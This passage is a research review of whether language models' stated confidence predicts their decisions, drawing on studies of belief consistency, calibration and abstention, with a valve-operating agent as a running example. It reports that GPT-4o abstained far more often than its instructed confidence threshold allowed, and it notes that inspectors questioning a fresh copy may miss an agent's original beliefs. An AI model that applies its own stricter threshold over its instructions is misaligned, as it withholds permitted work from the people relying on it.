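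In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether a single number, a model's degree of belief, can predict what the model does, without examining its internals. They used 500 cases in each of three settings, which were screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They inferred the degree of belief from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also finds that larger models answer related questions more consistently.

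A model's belief can also vary between sessions. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, differences in the reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities the models then gave. The reasoning text is part of the agent's local state, so an inspector who questions a fresh copy of the agent may not learn what the original believed when it acted.

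### Whether to trust stated confidence

In Smolin and Wilder's study, a single probability stated by the most capable models predicted their other outputs over 90 percent as well as all the remaining outputs combined. The small models in Goel and colleagues' study did much worse. When asked to rate their confidence, they used only two values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both.

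A model's stated confidence may reflect something that influences its actions, even if it isn't the best guide to whether its answers are right. Kumaran and colleagues asked four models to rate their confidence in words and calculated it from the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers. The calculated confidence was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but both measures independently predicted when the models would abstain.

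The calculated confidence also needed correction, because GPT-4o's raw probabilities were far too extreme. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. After Kumaran and colleagues used separate questions to adjust these probabilities, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 5 percentage points.

An agent may also apply a different threshold from the one in its instructions. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given level. With the threshold set at 46 percent, it still abstained about half the time when its adjusted confidence was 80 percent. An agent like this would leave shut many valves that the belief rule allows it to open. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models also changed their threshold when the same decision was presented as a bet, while the more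 recent GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to the instructed threshold however they described the decision.

Smolin and Wilder's test compares a model's reports with its actions, not with the truth. An agent that underestimates how often gauges stick could do well on the test and still open many valves while the pipes are under pressure. To detect this, the engineer has to compare the agent's stated probabilities with the pressure technicians measure in the same pipes.
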